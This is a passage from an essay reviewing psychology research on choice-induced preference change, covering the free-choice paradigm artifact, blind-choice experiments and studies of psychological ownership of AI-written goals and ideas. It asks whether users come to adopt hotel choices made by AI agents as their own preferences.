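The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The model adjusts its attention in the same way, so it comes to give the most weight to whatever distinguished the chosen option from the rejected one.

Suppose hotels differ only in quietness, from 0 to 1, and someone's ideal is 0.5. They choose a hotel at 0.8 over one at 0.2. Both were equally far from the ideal, so each had a 50% chance. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the other settings at 1, the ideal moves to 0.51, and the chance of choosing the quieter hotel next time rises to about 50.5%. Each choice makes a similar one slightly more likely. In Hornsby and Love's simulation, the model began with no preference between two kinds of item and made 10,000 choices. It ended up strongly preferring the kind it had happened to choose more often at the start, although neither kind brought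 any reward. Hornsby and Love expect real preferences to become less extreme, because real options overlap more and circumstances interrupt people's routines.

Since the model learns about attributes, a choice should also change how much people like options they have never seen. Hornsby and Love tested this online with about a thousand people, who designed a toy robot by choosing its features. They then met a second robot made of all the features they had rejected, and both robots turned round to reveal random patterns on their backs. People liked a pattern that only their own robot had slightly better than one that both robots shared (an effect size of 0.09). They liked both of these patterns much more than one that only the other robot had (0.39 and 0.38). However, the other robot frowned, and participants had read that it disliked their design, so the larger differences may only show that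 people avoid patterns associated with someone who has been rude to them.

A second experiment is closer to the hotel case. Hornsby and Love asked 953 Americans to vote for one of two invented candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The chosen candidate then revealed a randomly assigned position on abortion, immigration or trade. On a scale from 1 to 100, median agreement with the right-wing position was 56 when the chosen candidate held it and 39 when the candidate held the left-wing one. These voters learned something important about their choice only after making it, like a user who approves a hotel for its price and then discovers that it is quiet. But the effect was modest. A random participant from the first group would lean further right than one from the second about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The question also asked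 how far people agreed with "your candidate", so some may have agreed out of momentary loyalty.

Everyone in both experiments chose a robot or a candidate for themselves, so the results can't show whether it matters who chose. The model's equations don't resolve this either, because they have no term for who made the choice. If the hotel user's mind treats the approved hotel as a choice, the model predicts that they will come to like other quiet hotels too, including ones they have never heard of.

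The model also predicts that a display that gives users more to choose from might change their tastes more. If the agent proposes a single hotel and the model includes no alternative, the probability of that hotel is already 100%, so the error is zero and nothing changes. If the agent instead shows a shortlist with its own pick highlighted, the approved hotel can differ from the other options, and the ideal moves. This prediction follows from the equations, not from any experiment, and it would no longer hold if users treated refusing as an option in its own right.

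### When rationalising is a sensible way to learn

It is not obvious why people would infer what they want from what they did. Cushman gives the example of someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room. If this person concludes that they never wanted cookies, they are still in the wrong room and now also have a false belief about what they wanted.

Cushman argues that rationalising is useful nonetheless, because people often act on instinct, habit and social norms rather than reasoning, and evolution, past rewards and culture have shaped these to be mostly beneficial. Someone who recoils from a snake by instinct may not know that snakes can be venomous. If they explain the recoil by deciding that snakes are dangerous, they are wrong about why they moved, but their belief about snakes is true and will help them plan. Cushman calls this a "useful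 fiction". This account goes further than Bem's theory, because in it people form new beliefs and desires and then actually hold them. Cushman's main evidence is that people are more likely to choose something if they have chosen it before, which some of the experiments on choice-induced preference change support.

The argument depends on a person's behaviour carrying information about what is good for them. An approval may carry very little. If someone clicks "approve" on a hotel booking out of habit, the habit formed because clicking makes prompts go away, so the click reflects their experience of prompts rather than hotels. The choice of hotel could be more informative, but the agent made that choice.

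Cushman's account covers learning from what others do. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman might follow the taboo, notice that she avoids shellfish and conclude that it must be dangerous. Or she might see other women avoid it, assume they know something she doesn't, and adopt the belief she attributes to them. She reaches the same conclusion either way. The hotel user can likewise reason from their own click or from the agent's pick.

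Nursing mothers can learn from one another to avoid toxic shellfish because it is bad for all of them. But people vary in how much they like quiet hotels, so an agent's pick is evidence of a user's taste only if the agent chose with that user in mind. If it chose the hotel that paid the highest commission, the desire that would make the choice rational is somebody else's.

Cushman describes the inference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

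$$P(\text{desires, beliefs} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{desires, beliefs}) \times P(\text{desires, beliefs})$$

An explanation of an action is better supported the more plausible it was beforehand and the better it would have predicted the action. Cushman claims that simpler processes, perhaps including the ones Festinger described, produce roughly the same results as this calculation, so people need not do it, even unconsciously.

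### A worked example

Suppose a user thinks they are equally likely to prefer quiet hotels or central ones, and then finds that they have a booking at a quiet one. How much the booking should change this belief depends on who they think picked the hotel.

| Who the user thinks picked the hotel | Chance of a quiet pick if they prefer quiet | Chance of a quiet pick if they prefer central | Belief afterwards that they prefer quiet |
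|---|---|---|---|
| The user, who follows their own taste 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| An agent that picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An agent that matches their taste 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Either the user or a random agent, with even odds | 65% | 35% | 65% |

To get the figure in the first row, multiply each chance by the starting belief of 50%, which gives 0.40 for quiet and 0.10 for central. The share for quiet is 0.40 out of 0.50, or 80%. In the last row, the chance of a quiet pick is the average of the user's 80% and the random agent's 50%. (The table leaves out the approval itself, which adds little if the user would have approved a central hotel just as readily.)

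If the agent actually picked at random, the booking is no evidence of the user's taste, and their belief should stay at 50%. It can still rise to 65% if they are unsure who chose, or to 70% if they know the agent chose but trust it to know what they like. So people can adopt an agent's choice because they are confused about who made it or because they trust the agent.

Confusion and misplaced trust call for different remedies. A label saying that the agent picked the hotel would clear up the confusion and bring the 65% back to 50%, assuming the user reads and remembers it. But the label wouldn't correct misplaced trust, and might even encourage it. A trusting user would need to know how the agent chose, such as by taking the cheapest room on a list. Trust can also be justified. If the agent has studied three years of bookings and matches the user's taste 70% of the time, a user who moves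 to 70% has learned something about their own taste.

Repetition can make the confusion much worse. An agent that picked at random would book central hotels half the time, so its effects on a confused user would roughly cancel out. If an agent books quiet hotels for everybody, its bookings provide no more information about this user's taste, but each one makes a confused user more likely to believe they prefer quiet hotels. If the user gives even odds each time that the choice was their own, their confidence in that preference would rise from 50% to 65% after one booking, about 78% after two, and about 86% after three.

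Preference construction plausibly explains why the students in Olson and colleagues' experiment moved towards answers that they knew weren't theirs. Confusion doesn't easily explain the shift, since they knew this, and neither does trust, since they had no reason to think that the researchers knew them better than they knew themselves. Someone looking for reasons to like a quiet hotel will remember bad nights above busy streets, but probably not the evenings they enjoyed in a crowded square. Those memories are real but one-sided, and labelling the booking as the agent's choice wouldn't prevent the person from remembering selectively.

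## Does choosing change preferences, and does it matter who chose?

People should like an option more after choosing it, whether they infer their tastes from what they did, ease their discomfort or remember selectively. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change and have looked for it since 1956. For about fifty years, most of them used a method that could produce the effect even in people whose tastes never changed. The effect still appears in better experiments, but it is smaller. Only a few researchers have tested what happens when a computer makes the choice, and their results are less conclusive than they first appear.

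### Rating, choosing and rating again

The psychologist Jack Brehm designed the standard experiment, which researchers call the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate a set of items, such as household goods or art prints. They then choose between two that they rated about equally, and afterwards rate the whole set again. Typically, the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers add the two movements together and call the total the spread:

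$$\text{spread} = (c_2 - c_1) + (r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the first and second ratings of the chosen item, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are those of the rejected one. Dozens of experiments produced a positive spread, and most researchers concluded that choosing had changed what people liked.

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that spread can appear without any change in liking. Suppose someone likes a quiet hotel slightly more than a central one, and would on average rate them 6 and 5 out of ten. Nobody's ratings are exact, and this time both hotels get 5.5. The experimenter pairs them because the ratings match, and the person picks the quiet one. When they rate the hotels again, they will make different errors, so the best guess is that the new ratings will be close to 6 and 5. The chosen hotel's rise plus the rejected hotel's fall then gives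 a spread of (6 − 5.5) + (5.5 − 5) = 1, although the person's taste hasn't changed.

People sometimes pick the option they like less. If this person picks the quiet hotel 80% of the time, the spread will average 1 those times and −1 the rest, for an overall average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It would average zero only if they chose at random. This problem arises because participants themselves decide which item counts as "chosen", and their decision contains information about their taste that was not captured by the first ratings.

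Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment with artificial participants whose tastes never changed. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items still spread apart when the two items had equal first ratings. The spread almost vanished when one item was clearly better, because the choice then added little information about tastes beyond the first ratings. Researchers had long counted this pattern as evidence for dissonance theory, which also predicts it because a hard choice should cause more discomfort than an easy one.

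The same mistake can affect experiments without a second rating. In 2007, Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. The children picked the rejected sticker 37% of the time. Other children were given one of the first two stickers at random, and they picked the other sticker from that pair over the third 53% of the time. Six capuchin monkeys choosing between colours of M&M's behaved similarly, according to The Psychologist.

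Rejecting a sticker may not have made the children like it less, even though their later choices suggest it did. Suppose a child chooses sticker A over B, and is then offered B or a third sticker, C. If the child has even a slight order of preference, it is probably ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of those three. As Chen and Risen point out, children whose tastes stayed the same should therefore pick B over C only about a third of the time, which is close to what the children did.

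### A mistake in the proof

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that if people's ratings contain some error and their choices partly follow their tastes, the spread must be positive on average even when nobody's taste changes. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the proof is wrong. It assumes that someone who rates two items two points apart the first time will, on average, rate them two points apart again. But a large gap is often partly due to error, and then it tends to shrink the second time.

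Suppose the person rates the quiet hotel 7 and the central one 5, but would average 6.5 and 5.5 over many ratings. If they choose the quiet hotel, its next rating will probably be half a point lower and the central hotel's half a point higher, a spread of −1. If they choose the central hotel, the same changes give a spread of +1. If they choose the quiet hotel 80% of the time, the average spread is −0.6, so people would appear to like the things they chose less after choosing them.

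Alós-Ferrer and Shi's own counterexample is more general. Each rating is one point too high with probability $\beta$, one point too low with probability $\beta$, and otherwise correct. For the two options they consider, an observed gap of 2 shrinks on average to

$$\frac{2}{1+\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.2, the second gap is about 1.67. If people also choose against their taste one time in ten, the formulas give an average spread of −0.2.

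However, Alós-Ferrer and Shi also prove that Chen and Risen are right whenever the two first ratings are equal, as in the example with two ratings of 5.5. Many experimenters deliberately pair items with equal ratings, so the criticism still applies to their results. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the method is flawed, but argue that the older research as a whole still provides some evidence. If error alone produced the spread, experiments with unequal ratings should sometimes have found a negative one, and researchers hardly ever reported that. The argument is fair but indirect, and as they acknowledge, researchers may have left such results unpublished.

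### What is left after correction

One way to deal with the artifact is to measure and subtract it. Chen and Risen had some participants rank 15 art prints, choose between the ones they had ranked 7th and 9th, and rank all 15 again. Others ranked the prints twice before making that choice. Their choice revealed just as much about their taste, but it couldn't have changed rankings they had already given.

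In the first experiment, with 80 students, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among those who chose between the rankings and by 1.75 places among those who chose at the end. The difference was far from significant. Chen and Risen then reanalysed the data in the traditional way, leaving out people who chose their lower-ranked print, but only from the group that chose between the rankings. This produced a significant apparent effect of choosing (p = 0.046).

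These students had made a dozen choices and expected to receive only one of the prints, so perhaps they had little reason to convince themselves that they liked the ones they chose. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would get the print they chose. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 1.94 places when students chose after the first ranking and before the second, and by 0.94 places when they chose after both (p = 0.06). About half of the apparent effect was therefore an artifact, and the other half may have been real.

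Other researchers later used this design and similar ones. In *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change*, for example, people's ratings moved clearly further towards choices they had made before the second rating than towards choices they made after it. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that removed the artifact. The table compares its estimate with two that Izuma and Murayama report. Effect sizes are in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

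| Experiments combined | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 older results, artifact not removed | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| 4 early results, artifact removed | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| 43 studies up to 2021, artifact removed | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

An effect of 0.40 is moderate. In an experiment with two separate groups, a random person who had chosen would show more spread than one who hadn't about 61% of the time. The 43 studies had 2,191 participants in total, or about 51 each. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects when only the successful ones are published, but Enisman and colleagues found no evidence of this. Choosing something probably makes people like it somewhat more, at least for a while.

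### A choice that gives nothing away

The most careful negative result comes from economics. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether choosing alone changes preferences when people have real money at stake and nobody deceives them. They registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance.

Participants made two rounds of choices between lotteries. One lottery, for example, offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and paid £1.50 otherwise. In the first round, half the participants saw it beside a plainly worse lottery, such as one with the same prizes but only a 27% chance of £4.70. The other half saw it beside a plainly better one. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose the original lottery over the worse one and reject it for the better one, so the researchers could control what people chose without tricking them. In the second round, everyone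 chose between the original lottery and a new one with different advantages, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise.

There were eight such pairs. People who had chosen the original lotteries in the first round picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average in the second, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times (p = 0.37). Another group, who had never seen these lotteries, picked them 6.06 times.

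After excluding people who had chosen a plainly worse lottery, Alós-Ferrer and Granic had 586 participants in the main comparison. This was fewer than the 650 they wanted for detecting an effect of 0.2, but they would almost certainly have detected one of 0.4. In four of the eight pairs, so many people favoured the original lottery that a previous choice could hardly have made a difference. In the other four, where opinion was more divided, the two groups still differed by no more than three percentage points.

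The lottery result and the meta-analysis conflict less than they seem to. Someone who takes a 32% chance of a prize over a 27% chance learns nothing about their attitude to risk and gives up nothing they could regret, so neither self-perception nor dissonance should change their preferences much. Most of the psychological experiments involved a choice between two options with different advantages, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that preferences may change only after a choice of that kind. If so, approving the only hotel within budget would probably change a user's preferences less than giving up a central hotel for a quiet one, which is closer to the choice Brehm's participants made.

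In induced compliance, the other classic method for studying dissonance, people argue for something they disagree with. According to dissonance theory, their attitudes should move more if they felt free to refuse. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). The attitudes of people who had a free choice about writing an essay against their own view did not differ reliably from those of people who had little choice. But the free-choice group did end up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral.

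This suggests, as Olson and colleagues' experiment also did, that arguing for something can shift people's views even when they don't feel they chose it. So for an agent's user, explaining the choice of the quiet hotel to a friend may matter more than having been free to refuse it.

### When a computer chooses

In some of the older free-choice experiments, researchers gave some people one of the items as a gift instead of letting them choose, and treated the difference between them and the choosers as the effect of choosing. This isn't reliable evidence about accepting what someone else has picked, because the comparison favoured the choosers. Researchers often left out the choosers who took their lower-rated item, about a quarter of all choosers. They couldn't leave out the equivalent people from the gift group, because they never learned what those people would have chosen.

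Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided this problem by making people choose blind. Participants rated how happy they would be to go to each of 80 holiday destinations on a six-point scale. The experimenters then told them that the study was about subliminal decisions, and asked them to press a button for the destination they preferred when two names flashed up too briefly to read. In fact the computer flashed only strings of symbols, then displayed two destinations with a star above the one the person had supposedly picked.

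These choices couldn't have reflected the participants' tastes. Yet when the 21 participants rated the destinations again, they rated the "chosen" ones about a tenth of a point higher than before. Their ratings of the rejected ones didn't change.

Sharot and colleagues ran two more experiments in which participants knew that the computer was choosing. The computer picked one destination from each pair at random, supposedly for the participant's holiday the following year, and the participant pressed a button to show which one it had picked. The 19 people in one experiment and the 20 in the other rated the picked destinations no higher afterwards. Sharot and colleagues conclude that choices change preferences only when people believe they had a part in making them.

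*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the change persists. This time one group chose openly between destinations, while a computer chose for the other group. Two and a half to three years later, the researchers reached nine people from each group. Those who had chosen for themselves still gave higher ratings to the destinations they had picked from equally rated pairs, while the computer's choices produced no such change in the other group.

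It would be remarkable if a button press still affected people's ratings three years later, but nine people is a very small group, and the method doesn't fully remove Chen and Risen's artifact. To estimate the artifact, the researchers had the computer group make their own choices at the end. That group's ratings had already risen for the destinations they later picked, though by less than in the group that chose first. Izuma and Murayama object that choices made after three years may be noisier than choices made on the day, and so a poor control. They also point out that Sharot and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups for the immediate ratings but not for those three years later.

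In pairs whose destinations had received unequal first ratings, participants rated the destinations they had chosen lower after three years than at first, and the ones they had rejected higher. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution. It may just be the shrinking gap that Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe, since people mostly choose the option they rated higher.

None of these participants had gone on the holidays. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 study of business school graduates and their jobs, which suggests that people stop overrating what they chose once they have experienced it but keep underrating what they rejected. A guest at the quiet hotel would soon know what it was like, but could go on thinking slightly less of the central one unless they stayed there too.

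### How much the computer experiments show

The experiments are too small to show that people don't adopt an agent's choices as their own when they know the agent made them. With 20 people, a standard test would detect an effect of 0.4 only about 40% of the time. Even if a computer's choices affected people as much as their own choices do on average, two experiments of this size would both miss the effect about 36% of the time. Still, there is no hint that they missed one. In the first experiment, ratings of the selected destinations fell slightly.

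A null result in one group and a positive result in another also don't show that the groups differ. With two groups of 20, a test would detect a difference of 0.4 less than a quarter of the time. According to Izuma and Murayama, the difference between blind choices and the computer's choices in the 2010 study is significant only with a one-tailed test, the more lenient kind. Sharot and colleagues' regression gives a stronger result (p < 0.01), but its final model compares the destinations people thought they had chosen with all the others, including those they had rejected, so it doesn't directly test whether it matters who chose.

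The 2012 paper adds less than it seems to, because the researchers had already published some of its computer group's immediate ratings in 2010. The ratings from years later are all new, but they come from only nine people.

Even a much larger version of these experiments would differ from using an agent. The computer chose at random, and the instructions didn't suggest that it used what participants had said about their tastes. People have no reason to take a random pick as a sign of what they like, but they may have reason to take an agent's pick that way if the agent knows their past bookings.

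The choices were also hypothetical: participants would not travel to a destination because a star had appeared above its name, so they didn't have to come to terms with going there. Chen and Risen found tentative evidence of a real effect only when students were certain to get the print they chose. An agent's user is usually in a similar position, because they get the hotel the agent chose.

The button press is perhaps the most important difference. Participants in the computer groups pressed a button to report what the computer had selected. They couldn't refuse it or ask for another, and nothing depended on their answer. Someone who approves a booking also presses a button in response to a choice they didn't make, but the press has an effect, and they could have declined. An approval therefore falls between the two conditions Sharot and colleagues compared, and we can't tell from their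 results which it resembles more.

### Believing that one chose

In the blind-choice experiment, participants believed they had chosen a destination, though they hadn't. In *The Spreading of Alternatives*, Luo and Yu ask whether it is the choice itself that matters or the choice a person believes they made. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that belief matters a good deal, since people who are handed a photo of the face they rejected, as if they had chosen it, often pick that face later.

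Egan and her colleagues later ran a blind version of their experiment with children and monkeys (Egan, Bloom and Santos, 2010, *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*). The children chose between two hidden objects, then between the one they had rejected and a third. The monkeys only had the illusion of choosing, because the experimenter had already decided which object they would get. Both children and monkeys avoided what they had apparently rejected, but not when an experimenter had openly chosen for them. This looks like the result in adults, although children and monkeys are far less able to rationalize their choices.

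Izuma and Murayama are not persuaded, because the children's second choice was also blind, and a blind choice is a poor measure of what someone likes. The monkeys could see their options the second time, but they had to choose ten times in a row. If choosing changes preferences, these ten choices could have changed them too.

*I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) tested which kinds of choice matter, using the same subliminal cover story with computer-generated faces. People rated a face higher after they believed they had picked it as the one they preferred, but their ratings didn't change when they believed they had picked the one they liked less. In a third experiment, participants picked the face they preferred on some rounds and the rounder face on others, and only choosing by preference made them like the selected face more.

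So choosing something may change people's preferences only if they think they are expressing a liking. An agent seeking approval usually asks whether it may go ahead, not whether the user likes the hotel. A user who reads that as a question about price or dates might not change their view of quiet hotels. An agent that asks "Is this your kind of place?" could have more influence, but nobody in these experiments answered either question.

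In the fourth experiment, 22 people made blind choices between faces. The researchers then told them the choices had been meaningless, showed them how the trick worked and had them sign a form. Participants still rated the "chosen" faces higher than before. The difference between chosen and rejected faces was only marginally significant, and no comparison group remained deceived, so the explanation may have reduced the effect without removing it. Still, a label revealing that the agent picked the hotel might help less if the user sees it only after coming to think of the hotel as their own choice.

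The table puts these results beside a later blind-choice experiment with pictures of landscapes.

| Experiment | What participants believed | People | Liking for the selected option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharot and colleagues, 2010 | They had picked the destination they preferred | 21 | Rose |
| Sharot and colleagues, 2010 | A computer had picked | 19 and 20 | No reliable change |
| Nakamura and Kawabata | They had picked the face they preferred | 20 | Rose |
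| Nakamura and Kawabata | They had picked the face they liked less | 20 | No reliable change |
| Nakamura and Kawabata | They had picked the rounder face | 21 | No reliable change |
| Nakamura and Kawabata | They had picked the face they preferred, then learned that they hadn't | 22 | Rose |
| *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* | They had picked a landscape | 44 | No reliable change |

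The landscape experiment had 44 participants, about twice as many as any of the others, and found no difference between the selected and rejected pictures (p = 0.62). That is still too few people to detect a small effect reliably, so the result doesn't refute the earlier ones. But it does mean that the effect of believing one has chosen isn't firmly established for blind choices, even though it appeared stronger than any effect of the computer's choices.

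### Liking without choosing

There is also evidence that preferences can change without people believing they chose. *Spreading of Alternatives Without a Perception of Choice*, a working paper by Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2024), reports three studies. They conclude that the gap between how people value chosen and rejected options can widen even when those people neither made the choice nor believed they had. They think people can rationalize such a choice much as they would one of their own.

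This contradicts Sharot and colleagues' conclusion. If Munz and colleagues are right, users could come to like an agent's choices more even when they know the agent made them. That is plausible and fits the preference construction account, since the reasons that come to mind may depend little on who chose.

An experiment on approval itself would need a system that chooses with some knowledge of the person, a real chance to refuse, and a result that the person has to live with. Researchers could randomly assign some people to be asked for their approval and others to simply receive the same option. They would then need to compare everyone in each group, including those who refused, because approving an option can reveal an existing taste just as choosing it can. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 between the groups, they would need about 100 people in each, five times as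 many as Sharot and colleagues had.

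## Do people remember and treat AI-made choices as their own?

People who have just received a goal or text that an AI wrote for them mostly feel that it isn't theirs. When asked a week later, though, people often claim a chatbot's ideas as their own. Both results come from writing tasks, and nobody seems to have tested whether users regard an agent's choice as their own after approving it.

### Goals written by an AI

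Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who made it or legally owns it. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) measured this feeling in people whose personal goals an AI had written. Their study draws on a theory that people come to feel something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately and investing themselves in it. A user who approves a hotel booking chosen by an agent does little of this.

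Chi and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who had not made New Year's resolutions for 2026 and asked them to write a reflection on the past year. They then randomly divided the participants into two groups. People in one group wrote three goals based on their reflections. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals from each person's reflection, and participants retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing. Two weeks later, 332 participants answered a second survey.

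| Measure | Wrote their own goals | AI wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Ownership on the first day (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| "Reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Commitment on the first day (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Ownership after two weeks (1 to 7) | 5.84 | 4.23 |
| Commitment after two weeks (1 to 7) | 5.67 | 4.35 |
| Acted on two or more of the three goals | 72.8% | 46.6% |

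The AI's goals scored higher on the usual checklist of whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. An AI judge gave the scores, and human raters who checked 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But people whose goals the AI wrote felt much less ownership of them than people who wrote their own. The difference on the first day was 1.38 standard deviations, so a random person who wrote their own goals would feel more ownership than a random person with AI-written goals about five times out of six.

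People's sense of ownership of the goals the AI wrote for them barely changed over the two weeks. It should have risen if people gradually adopt what an AI writes for them. People also remembered less of these goals than of goals they had written themselves, although the AI had filled the AI-written ones with numbers and deadlines.

Still, they agreed on average that the goals reflected what they truly wanted, with a mean rating of 4.92. Their ownership ratings averaged close to the midpoint but varied far more than the other group's, so some people probably did take the goals as their own. Nearly half of those who came back had acted on at least two goals.

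It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from who wrote the goals. People who wrote their own could pick something they were already planning to do, but the model had only a short reflection to go on, so its goals may have suited the people who received them less. Chi and colleagues calculate that ownership accounts for 32% of the difference in action, but a goal that suits someone will both feel more like theirs and be easier to act on. A third group, given goals that a human stranger wrote from the same reflections, would have helped separate the two explanations.

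Participants couldn't refuse a goal or ask for a different one, so they never approved any of their goals. A chance to refuse might have made the goals they kept feel more like their own, or it might only have removed the worst ones.

### Approving, steering and signing

People seem to disown work they merely approved. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. One person wrote of a task that didn't, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Respondents felt more ownership when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its output.

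Respondents could feel that work was theirs even if they couldn't have done it themselves. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they considered their own without AI, compared with 63% for the task they didn't consider their own. Two respondents who had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw felt that the results were theirs because they had directed the AI.

Some respondents said that rejecting bad output helped them. One said they often didn't know what they wanted until they saw where the AI's version went wrong. This fits the view that people construct preferences as they choose, and suggests that a user may learn more about their taste in hotels by rejecting three suggestions than by approving the first.

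The survey can't show how common any of this is, because only 52 people completed it, the researchers recruited them partly through their own professional networks, and most used AI heavily. The tasks people disowned were often chores such as routine emails, which they might not have cared about even if they had done them alone.

An experiment by Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, gives firmer evidence that ownership depends on what people put in. They had 29 people instruct an AI to write short stories. With two of the three interfaces, anyone who wrote a short instruction had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. People wrote longer instructions with these interfaces and felt more ownership of the stories. In a second experiment, with 30 people, the AI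 suggested ways to expand the instructions. They became longer still, but ownership didn't rise any further. (The ordinary interface always came first, so practice may explain some of the original increase.)

An agent could therefore make its choices feel more like the user's by asking for detailed instructions, even if they left the important choice open. A user who specifies the dates, the price, a desk and a late breakfast may feel that they chose the hotel, even though only the agent considered how far it was from the centre.

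*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2024), an older study, shows why it is risky to judge adoption by whether people credit the AI. In July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 30 participants each produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI-written one, chose one from three AI-written options and simply received the fourth. They then published all four on a website.

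Participants mostly said the three AI postcards should belong to the AI. Yet when they filled in the author's name, most signed as if they had written the postcards themselves, and only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any of them. Choosing a postcard from three options didn't reliably make it feel more like theirs than being given one, though an experiment with 30 people could have missed a moderate difference.

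Participants may have left the AI out mainly because they had to fill in an empty author box. In a second experiment, 96 people received a postcard and picked its author from a menu that included the AI, and 71 named the AI. Slightly more, 79, credited the ghostwriter when they believed it was a human called Sasha. So the participants were probably following a convention about whom to mention, like a user who says "I booked a quiet place" when an agent booked it.

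### Who had the idea?

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can remember what an AI contributed. Their 184 British and American participants wrote down 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then a sentence explaining each idea. They had to copy half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot, and came up with the rest on their own.

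About a week later, the researchers showed participants the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, then answered the same question about the sentence itself.

People who had done both steps themselves were right about the source of the idea 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Zindulka and colleagues report this as a 95% fall in the odds. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

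$$\frac{92.4}{7.6} \approx 12.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{37.7}{62.3} \approx 0.61$$

The second number is about 5% of the first. The chance of being right fell less steeply, by about three fifths.

Errors are evidence of adoption only when people mistake the AI's ideas for their own, not the reverse. Participants had only two possible answers, so we can work out the direction of the errors. The table shows how often they claimed each part as their own.

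| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Claimed the idea | Claimed the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 20.7% | 10.8% |

People claimed 62.3% of the chatbot's ideas when they had explained them in their own words. This is the clearest sign in these studies that people remember an AI's ideas as their own. But they also disowned 36% of their own ideas when the chatbot had written the sentence, which means they claimed 64%, almost the same share as for the chatbot's ideas.

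Participants probably inferred whose idea it was from who had written the sentence. They saw the sentence again but not the original idea, and they claimed far more ideas when they had written the sentence themselves. They also remembered something about the ideas, since among sentences from the same source, they always claimed more of their own ideas than of the chatbot's.

People who assumed that the idea and the sentence came from the same place would be right if they had used AI for every step or for none, and wrong otherwise. They wouldn't need to remember anything about the idea. This complicates the paper's conclusion that people remember sources better in those two cases.

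Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people had to guess, they credited themselves with 57% of ideas and 40% of sentences. So people claim only some of the items whose source they have forgotten, with a slight lean towards claiming ideas. This may be because a bare idea feels like their own thought and a fluent sentence feels like a chatbot's writing.

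People had little sense of when they were wrong. For chatbot ideas they had explained themselves, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

People claimed three times as many of a chatbot's ideas as their own when they, rather than the chatbot, had written a sentence explaining each idea. Writing that sentence is a bit like telling a friend why the hotel an agent picked is a good choice. If bookings work the same way, a user who explains the choice to a friend is more likely to remember finding the hotel than one who only clicked "approve".

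The comparison with AI-made choices isn't exact, because participants asked the chatbot for ideas and decided for themselves which to use. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember even less when an AI makes the decisions itself, but they haven't tested this. Their study also had no group that worked with another person. People sometimes claim human partners' ideas as their own without realising it, so the confusion may have little to do with AI.

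### Sources that people never take in

People may sometimes not register the source in the first place. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on six websites. Three websites had content written by AI and three by people. In a surprise test soon afterwards, participants had to say which website each statement came from.

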